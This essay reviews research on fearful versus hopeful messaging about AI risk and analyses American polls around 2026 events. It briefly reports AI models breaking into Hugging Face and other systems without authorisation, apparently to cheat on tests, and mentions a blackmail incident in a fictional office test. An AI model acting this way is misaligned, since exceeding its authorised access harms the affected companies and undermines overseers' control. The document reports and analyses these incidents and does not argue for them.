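Fear makes people think AI is more dangerous, but their support for regulation seems to depend at least as much on whether they think regulation would work. This interpretation rests on a few studies of AI and much more research on health campaigns. Researchers have done little to test whether a documented incident persuades people better than a warning alone, though the disclosures of 2026 make that question especially useful to answer.

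Debates about how to warn people tend to treat three separate choices as one. A message can be frightening or hopeful, depending on whether it focuses on the damage or on what might prevent it. It can describe a distant danger, such as extinction, or a concrete one, such as losing a job. It can also predict an event or document one that has happened. A message can combine these in any way, so a report on the break-in at Hugging Face is frightening and documented, while a promise that safety research will solve everything is hopeful and has no evidence behind it. An experiment comparing two messages that differ in all three respects can't show which difference mattered.

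### How a fear appeal is meant to work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by stressing a threat. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential theory of how people respond to one, the extended parallel process model, which *Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza* lays out step by step. People first judge how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). If either seems low, they ignore the message. If both seem high, they judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If they think it would work and they could do it, they act. Otherwise they are frightened and see no way to reduce the danger, so they reduce their fear by denying the threat or avoiding the subject. Researchers call acting on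 the threat "danger control" and managing the emotion "fear control", as in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*.

Suppose someone reads that AI models have broken into a company. She may decide that break-ins are routine, or that this one has nothing to do with her, and stop reading. If the news alarms her and the article mentions a bill that would require safety tests, she may write to her representative. If the article offers no remedy, or she doubts that the government could enforce one, the theory predicts that she will avoid the subject.

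*Appeal to fear in health care* lists three such defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953, long before Witte. People stopped paying attention, became hostile to whoever was frightening them, or forgot the message and played down the threat. Someone who dismisses every warning about AI as hype may be showing this hostility, though the charge can also be correct.

The theory needs some adjustment for laws, because readers can't pass one themselves. Their confidence that the government could carry out a law replaces confidence in their own abilities.

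### What health campaigns show

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Compared with milder messages or none, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.35). A shift of that size would raise support for a policy from 60 percent to about 71 percent. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation, much more than they changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Risk messages about AI similarly change beliefs more than they change support for rules.

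Fear messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, but those without one still had some effect. This contradicts the strong version of the theory, in which fear without a remedy backfires. An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses. Both findings can be true, because some people may respond defensively while the average response still moves in the intended direction.

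Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that highly frightening messages persuade better than moderately frightening ones. The difference in effect was −0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so the extra fear could help or harm somewhat.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, used 158 comparisons from many of the same studies to separate the effects of the two kinds of efficacy information. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 standard deviations when they included information that the remedy works, and 0.18 when they didn't mention whether it works. Telling people that they were capable of carrying out the remedy made no detectable difference. This helps anyone campaigning for a law, who can explain what the law would do but can't offer readers much to do themselves. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy did no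 worse than messages that didn't mention whether it works, though only 17 comparisons included such doubts.

Applying these averages to AI is risky. Four-fifths of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were about health, and about half of the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. Only 11 comparisons concerned the environment or society, where one person's action achieves little, and the effect in those was just 0.06, which would raise support from 60 percent to about 62. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found no reliable difference between topics, so the low figure may partly be chance. Still, those 11 comparisons probably resemble AI regulation more closely than advice about sunscreen does.

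Few studies follow people long enough to see what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals affected attitudes more than intentions. In the only reviewed study that measured behaviour, Sato and Takasaki found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not change how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

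Research on climate policy comes closer to the question of regulation. According to *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), people who felt fearful were more likely to support policies against climate change, while people who felt dread were less likely to. Fear might turn into dread when nothing seems likely to help, which would fit Witte's theory. But the researchers studied how people already felt, not how a message made them feel.

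### Fear against hope

Johanna Roniger compared frightening and hopeful messages about AI in a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article on existential risk. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe because people misused it or could not control it. The fearful article concentrated on these risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed one moved from fear to hope. The hope in these articles was that a catastrophe could be prevented. The optimistic articles in experiments on risk and benefit framing had instead praised AI's benefits, which gives readers no reason to want regulation.

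The fearful article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9 percent of the fearful article's readers rated existential risk from AI as "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. If the groups were of equal size, the margin of error on the 7-percentage-point difference is about 3.6 points, so the true difference could plausibly be 4 points or 10. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which may have limited its effect.

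Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support significantly. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that hope works better than fear.

The groups were too small to show whether one article persuaded people more than another. With about 300 people in each group, the difference between two articles had to be roughly 0.16 standard deviations to be statistically significant, but the risk messages in the framing experiments had raised support for regulation by only about 0.11 standard deviations in total. By the same reasoning, each of Roniger's articles must have raised support by around 0.16 standard deviations or more, enough to take a policy from 60 percent support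 to about 66 percent.

The hopeful article may have had a slight lead because its readers thought regulation would be more effective. They also found the article more credible. Belief that regulation would work seemed to matter even more for support than fear did, though people who felt more fear were also more supportive. Roniger noted that Republicans already saw more risk from AI than others did but were less supportive of regulating it. This would make sense if many of them doubt that a federal agency would help, although they may simply dislike federal agencies.

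Fear had its clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, which the fearful article raised the most. Support for the pause was higher among people who felt afraid and lower among those who felt hopeful. The contrast with regulation makes sense if people see a pause as an emergency measure. Someone who has just read that safety work is going well has less reason to stop development, but may still want an agency to make companies apply that work.

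Both the fearful and the hopeful articles made people slightly more inclined to look for information about AI risk or bring it up in conversation. This is mild evidence against the prediction that frightened people avoid the subject, but stated intentions are weak evidence of what people will do. Experiments like this probably also underestimate avoidance, because participants usually finish articles that they might stop reading outside a survey.

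Roniger called her study "highly imperfect" and said she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses. She wrote one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. She also did not randomise what people felt or whether they thought regulation was effective, and some may have thought it was effective because they already supported it.

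The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran larger experiments on a related contrast. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers three waves of surveys with 7,867 American adults. Although FrameWorks published it in May 2026, it dates the surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023, so they mostly predate the public argument about extinction. (The dates are slightly puzzling, because FrameWorks also reports preparing the surveys with the help of group discussions from August 2023.)

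One study tested messages about bias in AI and the harm it does. In its second wave, some people read a criticism of a society that puts corporate profits above the public interest, some read a vision of a future with good rules, and others read both. This comes close to testing alarm against hope. The study also measured support for specific policies and confidence that the government could reduce bias in AI, but the published effects concern only people's understanding of AI, not their support for any policy.

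Some of the explanations FrameWorks tested improved people's understanding of AI. Among people who read a message comparing AI to an echo of society's biases, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75 percent higher than in the control group. It was 6.5 percent higher when the message added that powerful people's interests shape the results. Messages about the people who design, test and run AI reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by 4 to 6 percent. Such an explanation might help readers of stories about "rogue" models, which can give the impression that nobody was in charge. Because FrameWorks tested 32 messages on several outcomes, though, a few of its significant results are probably due to chance.

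### Distant against concrete

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI risk would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want the public to demand rules that would reduce catastrophic risks, but argue that campaigners should build that demand by talking about everyday harms.

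In one study, researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. They saw each message about three times on average. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which performed most consistently. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

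Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people prefer. A theme's rank doesn't show whether it persuades people, because some theme has to come last even if they all do. The study had no control group and didn't measure whether anyone's attitudes changed, so its conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme" goes too far. In the Zurich experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction did make people take the danger more seriously.

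The survey also relied on people to predict their own behaviour. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs may therefore be a poor theme for getting people to sign petitions, even though it did best in the survey.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why talk of extinction fails to persuade. Reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover. They concede that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects. The argument about death looks the weakest. It comes from terror management theory, and Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of that theory's predictions about messages that mention death and found support for none of them. The lack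 of personal experience is a more convincing explanation, since it resembles the judgement of susceptibility in Witte's theory.

Distance alone can't explain the ranking. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic theme, did better than inequality and mental health, which concern harms people can already see. The message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the mental health average. Without it, that theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen sentence can change the average a lot, and this may also have lowered the score for existential risk.

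How vivid an AI risk seems may matter more than how distant it is. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about an AI risk, such as facial recognition bias or a harmful chatbot. For each risk, one version followed an individual victim and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Both raised concern, but the versions with a victim raised it significantly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future, so a danger that has not yet happened can still move people if they can picture it happening to someone.

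Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. In May 2023, the statement that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war produced a small peak in searches for "AI extinction", but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Searches for regulation rose only in August 2025, after reports of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and a lawsuit over a chatbot's alleged part in it. Searching for regulation doesn't show support for it, and some of the people searching may have opposed it. Raine's death was also both more concrete than a warning about extinction and an event that had already happened, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

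### Assertion against documented evidence

A fair test would keep the danger and the tone the same and vary only the evidence. One group might read that AI models could break into companies to cheat on a test, while another might read that OpenAI's models did so in July 2026. Both groups would then say whether they supported a particular law. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

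Ward and colleagues came closest to using real incidents, because they drew all but one of their stories from news reports. But they compared accounts of victims with statistics about the same documented harm. The hypothetical nerve agent story caused more concern than the real ones, which suggests that a story needn't be true to worry people. It also involved a more frightening harm than most of the others, so the comparison can't show how much documentation adds. The study also measured concern about AI, not support for regulation.

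The website Clearer Thinking gave 200 people one-sentence definitions of 16 concerns about AI, and gave another 203 people the same definitions plus longer descriptions with examples. Examples are a kind of evidence, but the longer descriptions also explained each concern more fully, so any difference between the groups could come from the explanation rather than the examples.

Other studies have tested arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard book event that included a talk on existential risk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. However, people who go to a talk about extinction are hardly typical, and there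 was no comparison group. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less.

AI experts' views changed even less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that experts' concern rose slightly after they read articles on AI safety, but the data were too weak to show that the reading caused the increase. The experts had probably seen many of the arguments before. A new incident might affect them more than a familiar argument, but that too needs testing.

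Evidence could help persuade people. A documented break-in is harder to dismiss as science fiction and makes the threat seem more likely, which is what people judge first in Witte's theory. Low credibility made Roniger's fearful article less effective, and evidence might make such an article more credible. However, in the Focus Online experiments by Anand, King and colleagues, news stories taught people facts without changing their policy preferences. Accurate accounts also include qualifications. Readers who learn that the blackmail happened in a fictional office, or that OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards, may be less alarmed than readers of a bare assertion, though others may find the qualified account more convincing.

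Testing whether documentation increases support for a law would take a large experiment. If documentation raised support by 0.11 standard deviations, as much as a whole risk message did in the framing experiments, researchers would need about 1,300 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If the effect were half as large, they would need more than 5,000 per group.

### Is it wrong to frighten people?

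Many critics think it is wrong to frighten people on purpose to persuade them. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* reports this objection, along with mixed evidence on whether fear works. Fear is unpleasant and can hurry people into bad decisions. Someone with almost no influence over AI law may also gain nothing from worrying.

People who defend frightening warnings usually argue that some threats are frightening and that adults are entitled to hear about them. Most patients would want their doctor to tell them about a tumour, even though the news would frighten them. This is a good argument against companies or journalists playing down real incidents, but a weaker defence of warnings about extinction, because extinction is a forecast on which experts disagree, and an honest warning has to say so.

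The reply also doesn't justify causing more fear than the facts do, as when a headline leaves out the word "fictional" or a picture of a killer robot appears beside a story about office software. A commenter on Ward's study similarly encouraged people to be vivid but technically accurate, and warned that concern is a poor goal unless people have understood something true. There is also little practical reason to exaggerate, because highly frightening messages worked no better on average than moderately frightening ones.

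Hopeful messages can mislead too. The research on efficacy gives campaigners a reason to promise that regulation will work, but nobody knows how effective most proposed AI laws would be. Campaigners have no more basis for saying that compulsory testing will prevent a catastrophe than for saying that a catastrophe is certain. They could more honestly explain what a particular rule would do. For example, they could say that a duty to monitor hacking tests might have led OpenAI to notice the attack on Hugging Face sooner.

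Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy raises a different ethical problem. They recommend that campaigners mobilise people over jobs and children, partly in the hope of winning rules that would also guard against catastrophe. They are open about this, and independent audits could well serve both purposes. But a parent who signs a petition about chatbots has not agreed to the larger aim, and may feel used if she discovers it later. She may also lose interest once she is satisfied with parental controls, which Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge would leave the catastrophic risks unchanged.

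## Opinion polls before and after the warnings of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Americans were more worried about AI ending humanity than they had been two years earlier, and more of them wanted AI regulated than in the previous winter. The summer's break-ins and September's warnings probably contributed to both changes, but the polls can't show how much, because fears about jobs, disputes over data centres and a congressional election campaign could also have changed opinion.

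### Five days in September

On 8 September, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He said both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not claim it was fake. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Axios the next day (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

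His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). X counts views rather than people, so the actual audience was probably smaller, but few technical disclosures reach an audience close to that size.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. Stanciuc put this slightly more strongly, writing that the company "is not on a path to finding one".

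On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, although progress would "still seem fast". He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) that by then more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation and Sam Altman had backed a voluntary slowdown.

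All this came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and reporters connected the two. MPR News noted that both companies had announced over the summer that their models had got into real computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI then disclosed six more incidents in mid-September. Someone who answered a poll late that month could have been reacting to any or all of these events.

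Publication dates can also mislead. On 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, the Pew Research Center published a report titled "Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs". Pew had questioned people between 22 and 28 June, before even the July break-in, so the results describe opinion before the scares. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the main result, which is that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer.

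### Questions repeated in the same words

Three pollsters measured American opinion before and after the warnings. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares opinion in 2023 with opinion in September 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares December 2025 with early October 2026. Quinnipiac University asked in March and again in September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and reports the second result in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

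| Question | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) | +19 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) | −1 |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) | +6 |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |

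The rise among liberals is too big to be sampling error. Even if only 300 liberals had answered each time, the margin of error on the change would be about 8 points. But YouGov draws its respondents from people who sign up to take surveys, and Roser left all such polls out of his comparison because they can give badly biased results. This is a bigger problem for the level than for the change, since a bias that stays the same from one poll to the next mostly cancels out.

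The rise in support for regulation is less certain. If about 1,000 people answered each of the two polls, the simple formula gives a margin of 4.2 points on the change. Real margins are wider, because pollsters weight the answers to make the sample match the population. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a margin of 2.9 points for a survey of 2,140 people by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, whereas the simple formula would give 2.1. If weighting widened the margin on the change in the same proportion, it would be about 5.8 points, and the true rise could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 12 points.

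A long scare could plausibly have produced a six-point change, which is about 0.16 standard deviations. A single risk message produced a change of 0.11 standard deviations in the framing experiments. Ten months of bad news about jobs could also plausibly have produced a six-point change.

The share of Americans who expected AI to harm them in daily life barely changed between March and September, even after a summer of break-ins and a month of talk about extinction. The March poll had 1,397 respondents, and if September's was about as large, a true rise of more than 3 points is unlikely. People can become convinced that a future system might kill everyone without expecting more harm from the chatbots they already use.

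### A dip between 2023 and 2026

Concern that AI might wipe out humanity fell between April 2023 and late 2024, a decline that a direct comparison of 2023 with 2026 would hide. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about this possibility, and 46 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned. That November, YouGov (2023) put the same question to 1,989 adults, and the figure was 43 percent. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 adults from around the start of December 2024, when the figure was 36 percent.

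The first of those falls only just exceeds sampling error, but the second is clearly larger. Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, between the first two readings. Concern was slightly lower after these events and lower still a year later, which counts against the view that expert warnings reliably raise public concern.

Although the line for conservatives looks flat, their concern may also have fallen after 2023, as it did in the country as a whole, and then risen again. A YouGov survey from February and March 2026 gives a hint of this, although it asked about "a technology" ending the human race rather than AI in particular. It found that 41 percent were concerned, including 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will, so concern about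 AI was probably no higher than these figures at the time. September's figures of 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives would then both be increases, the conservative one about 7 points.

That inference is shaky, because liberals and Democrats are not the same group and people don't always answer surveys consistently. But it is reason enough not to conclude from two readings three years apart that conservatives were unmoved.

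British opinion seems to have moved in the same direction. In the week of Coxon's resignation, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which presented its British polling trends alongside the warnings. A rise in British worry matters for the American argument because the parties in Washington can hardly have caused it.

### What people told pollsters that autumn

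Most of the autumn's polls asked questions without an exact earlier match. They can show where opinion stood, though not whether it had moved.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of Americans polled saw at least a moderate risk of human extinction from AI. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73 percent were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but were also optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

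CBS found that most people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the AP-NORC survey of 24 to 28 September, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Forty-seven percent wanted them to slow down, and another 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The combined 77 percent is well above AP-NORC's 64 percent. It seems that some people who think the pace is about right still choose caution when asked what companies should do.

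In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails, including 74 percent who thought it very important. The standards question mentions a drawback, which most questions about AI regulation do not. But most of the public already thinks AI is moving too fast, and people who think so would hardly see slower development as a drawback.

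These polls do not form a reliable trend, because their results could differ this much even if opinion had not changed. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported on 16 September that half of 1,502 registered voters thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC finished its survey twelve days later, just after the warnings, and put the figure at 64 percent, 14 points higher. However, the AP-NORC survey covered all adults rather than registered voters, and the pollsters and methods differed. The first poll was also conducted for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had worked to defeat.

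### Two pictures of the same public

Pew found in June that 9 percent of Americans had a positive view of AI, while Quinnipiac found in March that 34 percent did. Pew offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", whereas Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more harm and more good unless they had no opinion.

The negative share was almost the same in the two polls, 52 and 55 percent. If underlying opinion was also the same, the middle answer drew about 25 points from people who would otherwise have been positive, 9 from people with no opinion and 3 from people who would have been negative. This estimate is rough, because people can expect AI to do more good than harm without being excited about it. Still, it suggests that the favourable third of the public does not hold its view strongly. Roser compared five surveys with randomly recruited samples and found more negative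 than positive respondents in every one, however the question was worded. In the most recent, which Ipsos conducted for ABC News and The Washington Post from 9 to 13 October, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good".

Wording affects answers about extinction even more. YouGov asks about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to worry about. In September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned in YouGov's poll, compared with 73 percent of all respondents in Quinnipiac's. Moderates can't make up the difference. If liberals, moderates and conservatives each made up a third of the country, YouGov's total would be about 68 percent even if every moderate were concerned.

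Some of that gap may come from the pollsters' methods. Quinnipiac calls random phone numbers, and people may be more willing to express concern to an interviewer than in an online survey. YouGov's 2023 surveys also had a fifth answer, presumably "not sure", which 11 to 13 percent chose. Only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer on the scale.

Fewer people say that extinction from AI is likely than say they are concerned about it. In May and June 2026, The Argument, an American magazine, found that about a quarter of voters thought it was likely. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were "concerned", about three times as many. The scares came between the two polls, but they are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Many people are probably concerned about extinction even though they think it improbable. Roser takes the 73 percent to mean that most Americans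 believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair reading, but the figure doesn't show that they think the risk is large.

Even answers about likelihood need a comparison. In an earlier YouGov survey, 44 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. That figure is less alarming beside the 70 percent who said the same of nuclear weapons, the 62 percent who said it of an act of God and the 25 percent who said it of an alien invasion. YouGov (2026) used a different wording for its British panel on 10 September, asking whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could honestly choose either answer.

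The clearest contrast is within a single Quinnipiac poll, in which 73 percent of respondents were concerned about human survival. All respondents were also asked which worried them more, and 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent chose AI agents doing so on their own. An editor could accurately run either "three in four fear AI threatens human survival" or "only one in three fear autonomous AI most". The second result is more surprising after a summer of headlines about "rogue" models.

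Support for regulation varies in the same way. Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for safety standards, 20 points above the 66 percent Navigator found for "more regulation". The word "regulation" may put off people who distrust government, while "independent safety standards" sounds like an ordinary requirement for consumer products. Navigator's respondents could also favor the current level of regulation, and 22 percent wanted neither more nor less.

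### The partisan gap

When Johanna Roniger ran her experiment on fearful and hopeful articles, Republicans saw more risk from AI than other Americans did. By 2026 the pattern had reversed. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who chose the more worried or stricter answer.

| When pollsters asked | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
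| 22–28 June | More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 24–28 September | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Early October | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Early October | More anxious than hopeful about AI | 46% | 34% | 12 |

The September figure on very serious risks comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which gives 45 percent for independents. The questions in the table differ, so it doesn't show that the warnings tripled the gap. The two questions with the widest gaps use demanding or political wording. A Republican might think AI's risks are fairly serious without calling them very serious. Navigator's October figures, which also came after the warnings, show a gap only slightly larger than the one in the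 spring.

YouGov's comparison by ideology is better evidence that the gap has grown, because YouGov used the same wording each time. In 2023, conservatives were 3 points more likely than liberals to be concerned about AI ending humanity, but in September 2026 they were 17 points less likely.

It is harder to tell when the gap between Democrats and Republicans opened. Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI in data from October 2025, but its sample of about 400 people was too small to reliably detect a gap the size of the one Pew found the following June. The gap may already have been opening in October. It certainly existed by June, before any model broke into Hugging Face, so the summer's scares can't have started it.

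Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. This may help explain the 22-point gap between the parties on the pace of AI. A Republican who sees AI as a race with China, as the Trump administration does, can want AI kept under human control without wanting it to slow down.

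Partisanship could also affect how people interpreted the warnings. Only 31 percent of adults in the AP-NORC survey approved of how President Trump was handling AI. A story about companies losing control of their models fits what Democrats already believe about the administration's light regulation of AI, while Republicans may see it as an attack on the administration. If so, the scares and the party divide are compatible explanations, because the same news moved one side more than the other.

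### How much can the scares explain?

Views of AI were getting worse long before July 2026. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, about two people were more concerned than excited for every one who was more excited than concerned. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. (In 2021 Pew introduced the question with a short definition of AI, but the answer options were the same.) In 2025 YouGov reported that Americans were increasingly likely to expect AI to harm society. Some milder measures hardly changed. The share who felt "cautious" about advances in AI was 53 percent in the late 2024 survey and 54 percent when YouGov (2026) asked in the spring. Some of Navigator's six-point rise would therefore probably have happened without any scare.

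Fear of job losses is the most obvious rival cause. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and in March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) put the share at 70 percent. Navigator found that people who were uneasy about their own finances or the economy were much more likely to be anxious about AI than those who were confident (49 against 29 percent). However, this fear was already widespread in March, so it could explain a later change only if it grew over the summer.

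The polls don't clearly separate concern about jobs from concern about safety. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about the AP-NORC survey, put pace and human control in the headline, while the summary beneath described "bipartisan concern over AI's impact on jobs". Both were fair, because about eight in ten people wanted the government to prioritise each. When Navigator Research asked for people's top two concerns, 44 percent picked safety and security, ahead of the economy and society at 35 percent each. But "safety and security" covered scams, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as well as AI threatening humanity, so the 44 percent includes many people who weren't thinking about rogue models.

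Concern about data centres could explain some of the demand for regulation, especially on the left, where people care more about environmental harm. It seems a poor explanation for fears of extinction, although in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, a text about AI's electricity use also lowered people's opinion of what AI would do for humanity in general. Anger about a nearby data centre may make people more willing to believe the worst about AI.

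Quinnipiac's flat result is evidence against both jobs and data centres as the cause of a large change in opinion between March and September. Either should have led more people to expect AI to harm their day-to-day lives, but that share did not rise. The figures that rose were on questions about extinction and regulation, roughly as one would expect if stories about loss of control were responsible. This is the best argument from the polls that the scares mattered, but it relies on one question where the figure was already 55 percent and on comparisons that begin in different years.

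Timing gives some further support. Navigator's published comparison has figures on regulation only for December and October, but Navigator also tracked how many people placed AI among the top five issues for Washington. That share rose 4 points in the eight months to August and 10 points in the next two months, when the warnings appeared. Most of an election campaign also fell in those two months, and voters were hearing more about politics of every kind.

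The repeated questions are more trustworthy than the rest mainly because differences in wording can't explain changes in their results. Wording could explain some or all of the rise implied by claims such as "73 percent now fear extinction", because the earlier figures that people have in mind usually come from YouGov's stricter question.

The evidence suggests that the scares sped up a change already under way, with the largest effect on liberals' fears of extinction and a smaller one on support for regulation. A more precise estimate would require a poll from the first week of September, with the same questions repeated two weeks later. Those polls would measure only the effect of the warnings, and measuring the effect of the break-ins would also have required a poll in early July.

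### Did the concern last?

The latest of these surveys, by Ipsos, ended on 13 October, five weeks after Coxon resigned. Roser published his comparison on 16 November, but its five main surveys date from between March and October, so it does not show that opinion held up into November. Discussion of the subject continued that month, when Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In a more hopeful message than Hubinger's 10 percent, he also objected to thinking of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what companies and governments do.

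Concern about extinction fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, which is a reason to expect some fading after the warnings of 2026 as well. However, the 2026 warnings followed real break-ins, whereas those of 2023 were forecasts, and more disclosures kept arriving in October. Contributors to The Argument, discussing its poll before the summer, suggested that opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, though such a change may not last.

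The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put the same core questions about AI to about 1,300 randomly recruited adults in February and March, and to a similar number in June and July. The second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By running a third round with the same questions, the Center could show how far opinion has moved since then and whether it has begun to move back.

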